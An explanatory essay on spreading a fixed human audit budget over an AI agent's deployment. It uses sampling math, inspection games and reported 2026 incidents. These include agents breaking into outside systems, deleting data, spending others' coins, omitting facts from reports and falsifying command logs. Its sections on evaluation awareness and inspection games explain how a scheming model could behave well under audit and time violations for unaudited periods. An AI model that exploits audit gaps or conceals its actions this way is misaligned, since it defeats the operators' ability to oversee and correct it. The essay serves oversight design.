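# How to spread limited human auditing over the life of an AI deployment

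## What has to be decided, and what the answer depends on

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions on other systems, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and filling in forms. Companies let agents work for hours without a person watching, and a busy agent can take more actions in a day than a reviewer can check in a month. The company that operates an agent cannot directly verify its intentions. The company has a record of the agent's actions and a few people who can read parts of it, and must decide how to spread those people's time over the life of the deployment.

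An *audit* here is a person's examination of records of what one AI agent did, to find out whether it acted against its instructions or its operator's interests. The word often has a broader meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for outside experts' verification of an AI developer's safety and security claims, together with their evaluation of the developer's practices against relevant standards. The *audit budget* is the fixed number of human hours available for audits over the whole deployment, and *coverage* is the share of actions, or of time periods, that the auditors examine.

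If an agent is merely careless, its errors don't depend on when audits happen, so almost any representative sample gives a fair estimate of its error rate. The harder case is a *scheming model*, an AI that pursues aims its operators would reject and behaves well when it expects a check. The timing of audits affects how such a model behaves, and therefore what there is to find.

Companies already face a simpler version of the timing question when they audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) compares annual, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits of a developer's safety controls. It notes that auditing too rarely lets weaknesses persist, while auditing too often raises costs and wears out the staff who answer the auditors' questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) considers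 independent evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. It lists visits that are periodic, unannounced, prompted by an event, or made at the developer's discretion. All these options also apply to auditing an agent.

### A million actions and a thousand hours

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions in 12 months and its operator has 1,000 hours for audits, about half a year's work for one full-time employee. Reviewing one action takes 15 minutes, so reviewing all of them would take 250,000 hours, or more than a hundred people working full-time for the year. The operator therefore has to leave nearly all the actions unreviewed.

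The budget allows 4,000 reviews of single actions, which cover 0.4% of all actions. It could instead go to three thorough audits of a whole month each, at about 333 hours apiece, which cover 25% of the months. The 25% overstates how much the auditors examine, because a month holds some 83,000 actions and 333 hours leave about 14 seconds for each, too little to read them all. The auditors have to search the records, follow up what looks odd and piece together sequences of events, which gives them context that single-action reviews lack. If an agent moves data out of the company in forty steps, each harmless by itself, a reviewer who sees one step will probably pass it, while an auditor who works through the whole month has some chance of seeing the pattern.

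The numbers are round and invented, but the proportions are not unusual. A company with ten times the staff would still read only 4% of the actions one by one.

### Three basic schedules

*Front-loaded auditing* means spending most of the audit budget early in the deployment. In the example, the operator might audit January, February and March thoroughly and then stop. This concentrates auditing in the period when the operator knows least about the agent, and a fault found in January spares the company eleven months of its consequences. But nobody audits the agent for the remaining nine months, and a model that can recognise tests may behave well through the first three. Even an honest agent changes over time, because operators update the model, the tools and the instructions. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

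*Random auditing* means choosing what or when to audit by chance, with probabilities fixed beforehand. For example, the operator randomly selects 4,000 of the million actions, or three of the twelve months. Each action then has the same chance of being reviewed, and the agent cannot predict when it will go unaudited. The drawback is that the auditing is spread thinly over the whole deployment. If misconduct is rare, the reviewers spend nearly all of their thousand hours reading actions with nothing wrong in them.

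In *suspicion-triggered review*, people audit what an automated filter, a complaint or an earlier finding has marked as suspicious. This directs their time to where trouble seems most likely, and AI developers rely on it heavily. But there can be more flags than people have time to review. A filter that marks only 1% of the million actions produces 10,000 flags, but people can review only 4,000. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, human reviewers see only part of what the automated screening of training runs flags, according to Charnock and colleagues. People also never see what the filter doesn't flag.

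The schedules can be mixed. Brundage and colleagues expect mature auditing of AI companies to combine periodic deep reviews, reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring. The practical decision is how to divide the thousand hours among audits in the opening months, random checks and reviews of flagged cases.

### Actions that went unnoticed in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 have made the question pressing. On June 26, an internal research model at OpenAI had to deploy contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose coins have no monetary value, as part of a training task. As Tom's Guide recounts in *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model could not get test coins from the usual free sources. It wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, went through a list of 362 wallet addresses, and found an account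 with enough coins. It considered whether using them was ethical, concluded that they were effectively abandoned, and spent them. Its final report did not mention where the coins came from. OpenAI discovered the episode on September 25, 91 days later. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, treats the case as a gap in authorisation and oversight. The loss was trivial, but the omission matters for auditing because a manager who read only the agent's report would have had no reason to look further.

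The second case involved real victims. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006 stored, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest break-in happened in April. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the April incident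 had gone undetected for roughly three months.

That search missed a set of runs, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The runs included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the wider search found no other case of similar severity. The Next Web, in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, observed that almost no other developer could have run a search this large, and that it had still taken until August to find an incident from January.

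Smaller cases followed the same course. On July 18 a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, but a spam flag kept it from reaching investigators. Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the police called the delay unacceptable, according to Geo News's *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the tip along with other unintended actions on outside websites and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

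These delays may not be typical. Many of the incidents happened in training or testing, where models often run without the safeguards of the released products, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the three break-ins it first reported. On the other hand, the known delays come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. The companies involved also store millions of transcripts and have the computing power to search them, but ITPro notes in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that many ordinary firms cannot see what their agents are doing.

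### Do deployed models scheme?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to scheming. Anthropic judged that the models in its four incidents were misaligned in two ways: they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, gives this view some support. No agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs.

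The same catalogue also contains evidence for the other side. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* gives the count of 44 as of May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that during that attack OpenAI's agents learned to falsify the record of their own commands, so that the transcripts no longer matched what they had done; investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. OpenAI has since disclosed that its newer model Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Researchers at Anthropic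 also report harmful behaviour in simulated deployments, though the company has made substantial progress on an earlier set of tests involving blackmail.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as scheming. A scheming model has aims of its own and hides them. The agents in these incidents mostly cheated or concealed things to finish their assigned task, which is alarming but different. The rest of the disagreement is about how much a lack of evidence proves. Anthropic relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which it acknowledges does not always include everything that bears on their actions. It has also withdrawn its first account, from July, of what Claude believed during the break-ins. In follow-up questioning, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious break-in, was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One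 model's inconsistent answers are far from proof of scheming, but this kind of sensitivity to observation would make a scheming model hard to audit.

On balance, the public record shows agents that are reckless and sometimes deceptive, but it does not establish that any deployed model has had a hidden agenda. An operator planning a year of audits still cannot assume that its own model has none. A reckless agent and a scheming one will both take actions they should not, but only the scheming one will time them around the auditors' schedule. The possibility of scheming therefore mainly affects how predictable the operator can let that schedule be.

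### Four facts on which the choice turns

**One irreversible act or many small ones.** In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Even a daily audit would have come too late. It would also come too late when an agent destroys data. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). A random sample of 4,000 actions has a 0.4% chance of including a single act of this kind, and even then the reviewer only learns of damage already done. An audit can help beforehand if it finds a milder form of the same tendency, or if the prospect of an audit deters the act.

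When harm builds up through many small violations, an audit can catch some of them in time to prevent others. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* reports a security vendor's finding that a coding assistant sent a file full of company passwords to an outside AI service in 10 separate sessions over three weeks. An audit in the second week could have prevented the later leaks. Random sampling is also more likely to catch one of many violations than a single isolated one. If *k* of the million actions are violations, a random sample with coverage *c* includes at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*. With *c* at 0.4%, the chance of catching at least one is 33% for 100 violations, 87% for 500 and 98% for 1,000, provided the reviewer recognises a violation on seeing it.

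**Whether the evidence lasts.** Anthropic could find a January break-in in August because it had kept the transcripts. An audit that can find violations committed before it began is a *look-back audit*. Where the operator can rely on such audits, an agent gains little by committing violations in a month when nobody is auditing. But these audits work only if the operator keeps its records. If the operator in the example deletes its logs after 30 days and audits three times a year, it can't recover evidence of what happened in the other nine months or so.

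Records can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts, because containers had reset and runs had ended early. Evidence sometimes survives in places the operator does not control, but operators should not count on this. OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, and outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

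**What the AI can learn about the audits.** Companies connect agents to email, calendars and internal documents, where audit dates tend to be written down. If the agent in the example learns that the auditors will examine only March, June and September, and won't look back at earlier months, it has nine months of *safe window*, time in which it knows that no one will catch a violation before the harm is done. If it knows only that the operator will pick three months at random, every month carries a one-in-four risk of an audit. The operator can publish those odds and keep secret the *realised schedule*, the dates actually drawn. Such contests between an inspector and a party with something to hide are called inspection games.

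Gaps in monitoring are worth hiding from an agent, as are audit dates. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found that changing a single setting caused an agent's traffic to be misclassified, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. An agent that knew of the flaw could have exploited it at any time, without knowing the audit dates.

**What happens after a finding.** The main argument for looking early is that a finding in the second month that ends the misconduct saves ten months of harm. It is worth much less if it sits in a queue, or if the operator corrects one instruction and carries on. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it identified the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI's internal monitoring raised an alert about the Hugging Face attack on July 19, and the next day the company found evidence that its agents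 were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The operator's response to findings also determines whether audits deter anything. An agent caught misbehaving risks restriction, retraining or withdrawal, much as a firm caught cheating on its taxes risks a fine. Whether that prospect changes the agent's behaviour depends on its goals, which the operator cannot verify. Findings also use up the audit budget, because investigating an incident takes far longer than spotting it. An operator who has scheduled all 1,000 hours in advance will have to cancel later audits once an early one finds an incident.

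## Auditing heavily at the start

An operator can learn the most from an hour of auditing on the day an agent starts work, because that is when the operator knows least about it. In the running example, full front-loading means doing all 4,000 reviews between January and March.

### What early auditing buys

Faults are easier to fix when auditors catch them early. If an agent misreads a rule for approving invoices, an auditor who notices in January has to correct one instruction and recheck a few hundred invoices, while one who notices in November has to reopen most of a year's accounts. The difference can be larger in AI research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a flaw which reaches a trained model is expensive to remove, because the developer has to retrain the model, and that by then the flaw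 may be impossible to detect.

Auditors also learn what to look for from early findings. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) run a limited number of test trials in rounds and use each round's results to choose the next trials, concentrating on situations that the agent will often meet but that its existing records barely cover. In two simulated tasks and a driving case study, this gave more accurate estimates of the agent's performance than the records alone.

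Old findings remain useful as test cases. After one of its models misbehaved inside the company, OpenAI built a new monitoring system and tested it by replaying some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that it judged the missed ones to be low in severity.

The harm that front-loading avoids is easy to calculate when a fault is present from the first day. OpenAI estimated that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Suppose one in 400 of the example agent's actions is similarly objectionable, or about 2,500 in the year. A reviewer who reads actions at random will on average find the first one after 400 reviews. An operator that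 front-loads its reviews completes 400 in about nine days, when the agent has taken about 60 bad actions, while an operator that spreads them evenly needs about 36 days, when the agent has taken about 250.

The advantage is greater for rarer faults. If one action in 4,000 is bad, front-loading has a 63% chance of finding a case by the end of March, against 22% for even spreading. Over the whole year the two schedules are equally likely to find one, so the only advantage of front-loading is finding it sooner. That advantage holds only if the agent misbehaves at the same rate all year.

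### What a clean result shows

Suppose instead that the 4,000 reviews turn up nothing. Let *p* be the share of the agent's actions that are bad. An action chosen at random is then harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such actions are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

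Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if 4,000 reviews find no bad actions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad actions is about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. At that rate, a million actions would include about 750 bad ones.

The true number may well be zero. The bound means that if more than 750 of the million actions were bad, a random sample of 4,000 would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. An operator who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the bound to about 1,150 bad actions. Reviewers also miss some bad actions, and if they recognise only half of those they read, the 95% bound doubles to 1,500.

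Reviewing more actions raises the chance of catching a bad one only slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions in a million, the operator would have to review about 26% of the agent's actions, which would take about 65,000 hours. If there were only one bad action, the operator would have to review 95% of them.

The bound also covers only the actions from which the auditors drew their sample. The agent takes 250,000 actions between January and March, and 4,000 clean reviews from those months put the upper limit on bad actions in that period at about 188. They set no limit on bad actions among the other 750,000. To extend the 0.075% to the rest of the year, the operator must assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the first quarter, which no amount of first-quarter sampling can test.

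Auditing three whole months still gives a sample of only three, so it doesn't solve the problem. Even if the operator drew the months at random from the twelve and the auditors missed nothing, three clean months would be compatible with as many as six bad ones in the year, because the chance of drawing three clean months from such a year is still 9%.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the number of audits an operator needs to find a fault of a given frequency. Bodkin and colleagues use it to plan *comprehension audits*, in which auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to see whether they understand it. These audits test people rather than the AI, but the sampling problem is the same. The top three rows of the table are Bodkin and colleagues' figures, and the bottom two extend the calculation to rarer faults.

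| Share of cases that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The calculation assumes that auditors choose cases at random and that failures are independent. Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 audits per quarter as a modest budget. That is enough to find a weakness that affects 25% of projects, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, 17 audits have less than a 2% chance of finding a failure. A short opening phase is therefore good at exposing common faults. In the running example, 459 reviews take about 115 hours and are almost sure to reveal a fault that affects 1% of actions.

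### A model that waits

A scheming model can defeat front-loading by behaving well until the auditors leave. It needs to know only whether the opening period is over, not whether anyone will review a particular action. A working agent sees plenty of clues that the period has ended. Files carry dates, someone may send an email thanking the auditors, and the agent may notice that it has wider permissions than it had in January. If the model waits for such clues before misbehaving, the 4,000 clean reviews accurately describe the first quarter but don't help predict its later behavior.

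Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considered a related danger in its 2026 Risk Report, that a model could deliberately underperform in an assessment to reduce the monitoring it faces. That concern is about tests of dangerous capabilities, but the incentive to manipulate results is the same wherever good results lead to less scrutiny.

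Most of the relevant research is about one part of this behaviour, the ability to tell a test from real use, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) reports a study of hidden misalignment that OpenAI ran with Apollo Research, an organisation that researches scheming in AI systems. The researchers counted covert actions, which meant deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. They trained two models to reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted these results. During one training run, the rate at which the model reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to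 20.6%. In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

A model's written reasoning shows only part of its awareness that it may be in a test, so Anthropic has begun to look at the model's internal activity as well. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, it found signs that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model put this awareness into words in 1.1% of conversation turns, while in 6.5% it appeared only in the internal activity, where a reviewer who read only the text would have missed it.

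The latest system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, suggest that models' awareness of being tested is still rising. Anthropic now uses an automated judge to score each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure and is not comparable.

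OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

Other methods also suggest that models can tell tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in every model. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. When OpenAI researchers asked a model directly whether it was in a test, it recognised standard safety tests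 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 comes closest to showing a model that behaves well because it expects to be checked. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

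Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated in most of the benchmark's other environments, but it did cheat on a coding task from a separate benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws. An auditor who saw only the environments where it hardly cheated would have passed the model. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

### What this evidence leaves open

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a finding that a model's behaviour changes little when the model says it is being tested.

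Anthropic tried to measure how evaluation awareness affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. According to the passages that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

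Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect. In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

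Success depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly took the test to be about warnings. They succeeded 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which gave it a reason to ignore the text in front of it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test matches real cases only approximately. The test still had some use, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

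The measurements are also unsettled. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the ranking of models by awareness can change depending on which model produced the real-use transcripts for comparison.

For an operator, the largest gap in these studies is that they examined tests rather than audits. Models recognise tests partly by their artificial features, such as synthetic data or inconsistent replies from simulated tools. An audit of real work has none of these features, and it happens after the work is done. A model that recognises every laboratory test may therefore be unable to tell which of its actions a person will read. However, it could easily use the date to tell that the opening period of heavy auditing has ended. None of these studies followed a deployed model through such a period and into the months of lighter auditing that follow.

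In its 2025 study, OpenAI said it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming. Research since then has made it more plausible that a model could wait out an opening audit, but there is much less evidence on whether any model would do so.

### Should a clean record earn fewer audits?

Companies often relax their checks on employees and suppliers who have done well. How far an operator should do the same with an agent after a clean opening period depends on how likely a scheming model was to pass it. Suppose the operator begins with a 5% suspicion that its model is scheming, and that an honest model always passes. If the opening audits would catch a scheming model 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 0.3%. If they would catch it half the time, the suspicion falls to 2.6%. If a scheming model can recognise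 the opening period and behave well throughout, the suspicion stays at 5% however many actions the auditors read.

In *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, the economists Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026) study what happens when an auditor relaxes as trust grows. In their model, an administrator pays an agency in advance for a series of projects. Some agencies always do the work, while strategic ones keep the money without doing the work if they gain more that way. The administrator decides whether to fund each project and whether to place it under an audit programme, which inspects with a fixed probability. The agency learns of this decision before it acts. An inspection always reveals what the agency did, and an agency caught taking the money gets no more funding.

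In the paper's equilibrium, the administrator places every project of an agency with a middling reputation under the programme until the first inspection. If the result is clean, the agency's reputation rises to the threshold at which auditing is only just worth its cost. This threshold is a probability of 1 − *c*/*b* that the agency is trustworthy, where *c* is the cost of the programme and *b* is the value of a finished project. From then on, the administrator audits only intermittently. A strategic agency does the work whenever the programme applies and takes the money whenever it doesn't. It can therefore pass every later audit, and the administrator learns nothing more from those clean results about whether it is trustworthy.

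Suppose the programme costs a tenth of a project's value and inspects half the projects it covers, and both sides value each period's payoff at 90% of the previous one's. The first clean inspection raises the agency's reputation to 90%, and later ones don't raise it further. The administrator then leaves about two in nine projects outside the programme, and a strategic agency steals the money for all of them. It behaves under audit because it expects the chance to steal that money. An operator that rewards an AI with unaudited periods could be giving it the same incentive.

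The comparison is imperfect because the agency knows before it acts whether the programme applies, whereas an operator can hide this from its agent. The model also rules out delayed inspections, which an operator with good records can carry out. Finally, the agency behaves because it wants future payments, while nobody knows what a scheming AI would want.

In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study a worker's probation, which corresponds to the opening phase of a deployment. An employer decides when to hire, when to fire and how hard to test in the meantime. A bad worker can imitate a good one with some effort, and gains more by doing so when the tests are stronger. Very intense auditing can therefore secure good behaviour while it lasts but reveal little about the worker.

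During a stretch of probation that uses one kind of test, an employer who decides from moment to moment tests less intensely over time. An employer who can commit to a policy in advance keeps testing at the same intensity, even when almost certain that the worker is good. Hiring ends all testing in this model, so the employer's decision is more final than an AI operator's. The result still favours setting the later audit rate before the first audit results arrive.

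Clean results can therefore justify less auditing for careless errors, whose frequency does not depend on when auditors check. They are a poor reason to cut the checks aimed at scheming, and a minimum number of those, chosen at random, should continue however clean the record is. Suppose the operator does 2,000 reviews by the end of March and spreads the other 2,000 over the remaining nine months, about 222 a month. The upper bound for the first quarter rises from 0.075% to 0.15%. If the agent begins to misbehave in April, in one action out of 400, reviewers will on average come across a case within two months, and they have a 99% chance of coming across one by December. If the operator had used all 4,000 reviews by the end of March, reviewers would not see any of these cases.

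### When to start again

A clean record belongs to a particular model doing particular work, and a change in either can make it out of date.

A new model version is the clearest reason to restart the opening phase of heavy auditing. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions and took disapproved actions far more often than GPT-5.5. The line that hardly affected cheating in Fable 5.1 cut it by four-fifths in Fable 5.2. OpenAI warns that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for trusting a more capable one, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*.

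Heavy auditing should restart when an agent gets new permissions, even if the model stays the same. In their work on test trials, Li, Bi and Ding show that if an agent has never been in a certain situation, its logs contain no evidence about what it would do there, and collecting more logs of the old kind doesn't help. For example, if an agent could only read the accounts until June, its logs up to then contain no record of it making payments. The same applies when the operator connects the agent to a new system or gives it a different kind of work.

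A serious incident should also prompt a company to reconsider how much it audits, even if the incident happened at another company that uses the same model. Charnock and colleagues recommend targeted investigations after serious incidents and material changes. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

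Restarts can use up the budget quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. If the operator gave each version 1,200 reviews, enough to bound the rate of bad actions at 0.25%, the reviews would take 900 of its 1,000 hours.

A restart after a narrow change can be much smaller. Suppose the agent gains the power to issue refunds in June and issues 5,000 by the end of the year. Reviewing 300 of them at random takes 75 hours, and if all 300 are in order, the operator can infer that at most about 50 of the 5,000 are bad. If the 300 reviews were instead drawn at random from everything the agent did in those months, they would include about three refunds. Even these smaller restarts are possible only if the operator has saved some hours from the opening phase.

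Restarting heavy auditing after a change works best for catching problems the model isn't trying to hide, such as a new version's careless habits or an agent's mistakes with an unfamiliar tool. A scheming model can notice a new permission as easily as the auditors can, and will expect closer auditing when it gets one.

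## Choosing audit dates at random when the AI may be watching

Random dates stop an agent from planning around a fixed schedule, but an agent that can tell when an audit has happened can still count audits. Suppose the agent in the running example knows that its operator can run at most three month-long audits a year. Once it has noticed the third, it knows that nobody will audit the rest of the year. During the Cold War, mathematicians worked out how an inspector should choose dates against an opponent who keeps count of inspections. More recently, AI-safety researchers have posed the same question in simplified models.

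### The inspection game

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call Dresher's model probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Others extended it over the following decades, and von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved a general version that allows several violations.

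The simplest version has *n* periods and *m* inspections, with *m* smaller than *n*. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect and, at the same time, the violator decides whether to violate. An inspection catches a violation only if both happen in the same period. The violator sees each inspection after it happens, so it always knows how many are left. It intends to violate once. It gains 1 if it escapes detection, loses *b* if it is caught, and gets 0 if it never violates. The inspector's payoff is the negative of the violator's.

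In the running example the periods are the 12 months and the operator has three audits. The game leaves out look-back audits.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) explains why, even with a single period, the only stable outcome is for both sides to randomise. If the operator is certain to audit, the agent behaves and the audit is wasted. If the operator therefore doesn't audit, the agent violates. With any pair of fixed choices, one side would want to switch.

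With several periods, the operator also has to think about the audits it will need later. Let *G*(*n*, *m*) be the agent's expected gain when *n* months and *m* audits remain. Its gain in the current month depends on what both sides do:

| | The agent behaves | The agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| The operator audits | *G*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | −*b* |
| The operator does not audit | *G*(*n* − 1, *m*) | 1 |

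If the agent behaves, the same game repeats next month with one fewer month left, and one fewer audit if the operator has used one. The agent can violate safely when no audits are left, so *G*(*n*, 0) = 1, but it has no opportunity to do so when the operator has an audit for every remaining month, so *G*(*n*, *n*) = 0.

The operator does best with the audit probability *p* at which the agent gains as much by violating now as by waiting. With a lower *p*, the agent would violate now and gain more. With a higher *p*, it would wait, and the operator would be using up audits that it needs later. The condition is

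(1 − *p*) − *b* × *p* = *p* × *G*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(*n* − 1, *m*)

In a two-month example with one audit and *b* = 1, the operator audits in the first month with probability *p*. Violating in that month gains the agent 1 − 2*p* on average. Waiting gains it *p* on average, because the second month is safe for a violation only if the operator has already used its audit. Both gains equal 1/3 when *p* is 1/3, so the operator should save the audit for the second month two times out of three.

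The operator can use this result to solve the case of three months and one audit. An agent that waits a month gains 1 if the operator audits that month and 1/3 otherwise. The condition gives a *p* of 1/4 and an expected gain of 1/2. The operator could repeat these steps to reach twelve months and three audits.

Von Stengel gives a formula that makes these steps unnecessary. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, and let

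*s*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0) × *b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1) × *b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)

The inspector should inspect in the current period with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*). The violator's expected gain is C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*). For two periods and one inspection, with *b* = 1, the probability and the gain are both 1/3, as before.

### Three audits in twelve months

The table compares four ways of setting three audit dates in a year, again with *b* = 1.

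| How the operator sets the dates | What the agent knows | What the agent does | Its expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | All the dates | Violates in an unaudited month | 1 |
| Uniform draw | The odds, and each audit when it happens | Waits for the third audit, then violates | 0.75 |
| Best draw against an agent that sees audits | The odds, and each audit when it happens | Gains equally by acting or waiting | 165/299, about 0.55 |
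| Uniform draw | Only the odds | Violates in any month | 0.5 |

With fixed dates the agent can choose among nine unaudited months, and it always succeeds.

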